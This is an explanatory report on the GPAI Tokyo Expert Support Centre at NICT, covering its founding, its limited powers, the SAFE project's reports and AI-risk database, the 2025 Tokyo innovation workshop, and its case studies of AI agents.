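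India and Slovakia shared the chair for the rest of 2024 under the merger plan, followed by Serbia and Slovakia in 2025. Singapore and South Korea co-chaired the Council meeting in February 2026. Their summary of the meeting (GPAI, 2026) listed priorities that included AI agents, data on computing capacity, a policy toolkit for countries outside the group, and getting more companies to report on how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct. A process that Japan started in the G7 is therefore now part of GPAI's regular work.

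The fifth Plenary took place at the OECD in Paris from 9 to 11 June, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Participates in GPAI Paris Meeting for First Time as Member*. The expert community has grown to more than 500 people. Its next workshop, on how to check whether AI systems are safe and reliable, is due on 8 December, according to the OECD's *GPAI expert workshop on AI assurance* (2026).

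## What is the Tokyo Centre, and what has it produced?

The Tokyo Centre helps GPAI's experts run projects. It is an office inside NICT, Japan's public research institute for information and communications technology. Since opening in July 2024, it has supported two reports and a database on the safety of generative AI, organised an international workshop in Tokyo and gathered case studies of AI agents.

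### How Japan set it up

Japan proposed the centre at the end of its term as Lead Chair. On 1 December 2023 the G7's digital ministers welcomed projects that a "forthcoming GPAI Tokyo Center" would support, according to MIC's *Establishment of the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024). GPAI's Ministerial Council approved the centre on 13 December at the New Delhi summit. The centre was also assigned the SAFE project (Safety and Assurance of Generative AI) at meetings during the summit, according to NICT's 2024 slides.

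The centre opened on 1 July 2024, two days before ministers announced GPAI's merger with the OECD's AI work. Its head is Yuko Harayama, a professor emeritus at Tohoku University with doctorates in education and economics. NICT's *Establishment of GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024) lists her earlier posts, including deputy director of the OECD's science, technology and industry directorate and full-time member of the Japanese government's science council.

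NICT said it was hosting the centre because, as an AI research institute, it could offer GPAI technical knowledge that the older centres lacked, and because its own researchers would learn about developments abroad. The first reason is somewhat overstated, since Inria, which runs the Paris centre, is also a computer science research institute.

### Its powers and funding

Under the merger plan, the centre has no vote in GPAI. Like the other two centres, it can propose projects through a seat on the Steering Group, but it is only an observer in the Plenary and needs the Plenary's approval to use the GPAI name.

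Most of the centre's current work therefore appears under a second label, "GPAI Associated Project", which the Montreal and Paris centres also use. GPAI's annual work plan lists these projects too, so governments know about them in advance.

Japan funds the centre, though neither MIC nor NICT gave a budget when they announced its opening. The centre can also work with outside funders, as it did for part of SAFE. Its total number of staff is unclear, but it has at least five people, since Harayama and four others from the centre travelled to a workshop in Brazil in May 2026.

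### The plan for SAFE

SAFE was the centre's first main task. It was meant to find practical ways of making commercial generative AI safe, in response to the G7's request for projects linked to the Hiroshima AI Process. NICT's *SAFE Project* describes three planned steps:

1. **Identify:** map all the initiatives and companies working on AI safety solutions.
2. **Assess and coordinate:** judge how effective and feasible these solutions are, and arrange collaboration.
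3. **Deploy:** present solutions to GPAI's members and international partners.

Even the third step only meant presenting solutions. Governments and companies would still have had to put them into use.

Inma Martinez and Cyrus Hodes, two GPAI experts who had argued for the project since late 2023, led it together and divided the work into three tracks. Martinez led the tracks on the technical safety of large language models and the governance of the data behind them. Hodes led the track on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people.

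The centre invited about 400 OECD and GPAI experts to take part and chose 18. They first met on 10 October 2024, and the working groups held seven meetings in all. According to NICT, the project's work finished at the end of that year, less than three months after the first meeting. That was very little time to survey the field, let alone assess the solutions in it.

The OECD published the first report on 2 September 2025, and NICT announced both reports the next day in *Publication of the SAFE Project Report* (2025). Neither report went to GPAI's member governments for approval because, according to a notice in each, the experts had planned it before the merger. Each notice also states that the report does not represent members' positions. NICT had earlier said the reports were going through approval at the OECD and GPAI.

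### The report on trustworthiness and data governance

The first two tracks produced a joint report, *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025). It surveys how governments and companies try to make generative AI safe, but includes no original model tests. Much of it covers wider policy, such as national laws on deepfakes, why small firms hesitate to adopt AI, and the contrast between the EU's binding law and the softer approach of Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom.

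They find that developers check their models with techniques of their own choosing, which nobody certifies. Some governments have set up AI safety institutes to test models, but these keep the details of their methods private so that developers cannot game the tests. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the institutes' results harder for outsiders to judge.

The most developed proposal concerns incident reporting. Several organisations already collect reports of AI accidents and near misses. They include the OECD and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation that worked with more than 15 companies. Cortés and colleagues argue that such databases should record more about which part of a system failed: the data, the model, the software, the hardware or the user. They point to aerospace and nuclear power, where engineers track measures such as the average time between failures.

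This would help with failures that are easy to recognise, such as a service going offline. It is harder to apply to a chatbot's misleading answer, because people first have to agree on what counts as a failure. The experts acknowledge that incident reporting needs standard definitions.

The report ends with eight recommendations, although its foreword mentions ten:

- treat fairness and human rights as part of AI safety
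- strengthen cooperation among the AI safety institutes so that it can survive political changes
- make safety the basis on which society builds its future with AI
- protect human creativity as a human right
- enforce rules on social media more strictly, to stop free speech from turning into radicalisation
- monitor the development of AI agents more closely
- report incidents in ways specific to each kind of system
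- work towards standards for reliable AI

Most of these recommendations are too general for a government to act on directly. The most far-reaching is that governments should challenge companies to stop developing agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The experts did not explain which systems this would cover or how governments should challenge companies.

In a September 2025 addendum, the experts wrote that the problems had grown since their original work. They proposed continuing SAFE as a research activity outside GPAI's formal projects.

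### The risk database

The AGI track produced a searchable database that links AI risks to possible solutions. *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (Hodes and Corruble, 2025) explains how it was built. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, led the research, and the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai managed the project. Funding came from the school, the Tokyo Centre and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology.

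The researchers first reviewed academic papers, company reports and existing collections of AI risks. They sorted what they found into a hierarchy, starting from broad categories such as misuse and loss of control. They then wrote short articles to a standard template and had them reviewed, with experts checking the content. They tagged each article by the type of harm, the type of AI and the stage at which the risk or solution applies.

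The result was about 80 articles of three kinds. Some describe a risk, its causes and its possible solutions, some explain an established solution and its limits, and some cover solutions still under development. A user worried about loss of control, for example, can find methods for detecting unusual behaviour in an AI system and isolating it if necessary.

Hodes and Corruble expect the database to reveal gaps, because a risk with few linked solutions may need more research. But they also write that the collection is not exhaustive. It has only about 80 articles, so an apparent gap could reflect solutions that the team had not yet covered, and would need further checking.

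Their report makes few recommendations, and they describe the database as a diagnostic tool that does not prescribe policy. The published version has a placeholder where the database's web address should be, though NICT's project page links to the database.

The Dubai school has since expanded the database under the name GRASP (Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness). It covers eight areas of risk, including discrimination, misinformation, criminal use and the effects of competition between AI developers, according to the OECD's *AI safety solutions mapping*. The school offers the mapping to GPAI and the Tokyo Centre. The project has continued mainly in the United Arab Emirates, which is not a GPAI member.

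### How many of the three steps were completed?

SAFE completed part of the first step and completed the third only in a limited sense. The database identifies many risks and solutions, but the plan was to map all the initiatives and companies in the field. In their summary, Hodes and Corruble promise a database of safety organisations and researchers, but they later list adding this information as future work.

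The team largely skipped the second step, assessment, so governments received a catalogue of solutions without the intended advice on which ones work. The database cites some studies of effectiveness, but its main purpose is to list what exists. The experts presented their work at GPAI's meetings in November and December 2024 and at an event during the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

### The Tokyo Innovation Workshop

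The centre's next large task was hosting the innovation workshop on 28 and 29 May 2025, part of the series that began in Montreal in 2023. More than 170 people from 41 countries took part, many more than in Montreal, and 137 of them attended in person.

According to the centre's own account in the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025*, about 41% of participants came from Asia, 26% from Europe, 13% from North America and 12% from Africa. Government officials were the largest group, at 44%. Countries outside GPAI also took part, and a minister from Ghana spoke on the closing panel.

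The organisers chose four themes after surveying experts: AI in developing countries, compatibility between countries' AI rules, multilingual and multicultural AI, and open-source AI. Participants split into 12 groups and then combined their ideas by theme. They produced five main proposals, two of which clearly led to projects in GPAI's 2026 work plan.

| Proposal in Tokyo | What it would involve | In the 2026 work plan? |
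|---|---|---|
| AI Living Labs for Impact | Collecting and sharing good practice, especially for developing countries | Yes, as an online platform |
| Multicultural AI Consortium | Datasets for neglected languages and tests of cultural safety | Yes, as a project on multilingual and multicultural AI |
| Map of AI governance frameworks | Detailed comparison of the measures in different frameworks, with exercises to see whether people can use it | Not among the named projects |
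| Compatible rules for using data | Voluntary standards and contract terms, tested across borders | Not by name, though two other projects deal with data sharing |
| More accessible open-source AI tools | A review of gaps in existing governance tools, then a classification of tools | Not among the named projects |

The OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* names seven of the nine associated projects for 2026 and describes only two as new projects built on the Tokyo workshop. The other three proposals therefore probably did not become associated projects that year, though they may have influenced other work. After the workshop, the OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI* listed guidance on open-source AI and comparisons of regulation among the ideas the OECD expected GPAI to take up.

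The multicultural project suits the host institute, NICT, which already researches speech translation. NICT researchers presented that work to Southeast Asian officials at a workshop in March 2026 (NICT, 2026). Large language models work best in languages with plenty of training text, and participants worried that this would exclude other cultures. They proposed using the UN's list of endangered languages to decide where new datasets were needed.

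The centre also takes part in a student project with the centres in Montreal and Paris. The project grew out of GPAI's earlier work on the future of jobs. The Japanese programme, in which students do field research, began its second year in May 2026, according to NICT's *Report on the Kickoff Meeting for the FY2026 Student-led Field Research Programme* (2026).

### Case studies of AI agents

After SAFE, the centre began studying how organisations use AI agents. This work is part of a core GPAI project run with the OECD secretariat, so it is closer to the governments' own programme than the associated projects are.

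The OECD secretariat began by comparing existing definitions of AI agents and matching their common features to the OECD's definition of an AI system. Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto did this in a 2026 working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, and also collected data on how quickly people were adopting agents. More than 190 experts attended a workshop on AI agents, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. In a post about the paper, the OECD said policymakers still needed more evidence of how different sectors use agents.

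The Tokyo Centre's case studies address that need. Harayama and Merve Hickok, an adviser to the centre and a co-author of SAFE, presented the plan to experts in Paris in November 2025. The experts suggested covering more countries and more subjects, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025).

At the June 2026 Plenary, Harayama reported results from interviews with companies and other organisations in several countries. Hickok presented the findings to the expert community on 11 June. NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Centre’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026) doesn't give the findings or the number of interviews, so readers cannot yet judge how representative the cases are.

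The SAFE experts had wanted governments to challenge companies to stop developing agents. The new project instead studies how organisations are already using them, which is a more realistic task for a centre that depends on governments' consent and companies' willingness to give interviews.

### Has anyone used the centre's work?

There is little public evidence that governments or companies have used what the centre has produced. The risk database probably has the best chance of being used. According to the OECD's post on the mapping, a key goal is to add the database to the organisation's public catalogue of AI tools. A listing would put it in front of more policymakers, but would not show that anyone relied on it.

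One policy success described in the SAFE report came from GPAI work that predates the Tokyo Centre. Cortés and colleagues write that the experts' 2023 proposal on detecting AI-generated content contributed to an EU rule requiring providers to mark such content. Alistair Knott, who co-wrote the report, worked on that proposal.

The centre has regular contact with possible users. In 2024 it listed Japan's AI Safety Institute, the technology company Fujitsu and Osaka University among its partners. In January 2026 Harayama spoke for all three GPAI centres at a forum in Hiroshima organised by the safety institute and Japan's Cabinet Office (NICT, 2026). These contacts could help the centre's work reach people who can use it, but they do not show that the work has changed any decisions.

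Assessments of the centre also come mostly from the people involved. In its account of the Tokyo workshop, the centre calls the event the most substantial in the series and quotes favourable comments from a survey of participants. These suggest that people found the discussions useful, but the organisers chose which comments to quote. ITEdgeNews reported the launch of GRASP as a world first and quoted Hodes, who worked on both SAFE and GRASP.

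### Rio de Janeiro and the 2027 work plan

The three centres held their next workshop in Rio de Janeiro on 19 and 20 May 2026, the first outside their home cities. Participants worked in five groups on four themes: helping people make informed choices about AI, cooperation on AI governance, using AI to turn local knowledge into wider discoveries, and cultural diversity in AI training. Harayama led the discussion on cultural diversity, which continued one of the Tokyo projects. Participants also returned to AI governance, which had produced no named project after Tokyo.

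Task forces were then to turn the ideas into proposals for GPAI's 2027 work plan. Governments are due to discuss the selected projects at the Plenary in December 2026, according to NICT's *Results of the Rio de Janeiro Innovation Workshop* (2026).

GPAI's expert workshop on 8 December also returns to SAFE's original subject. The speakers are from the British and South Korean measurement and safety institutes, two standards organisations and a non-profit group. The OECD has not listed anyone from the Tokyo Centre as a speaker.
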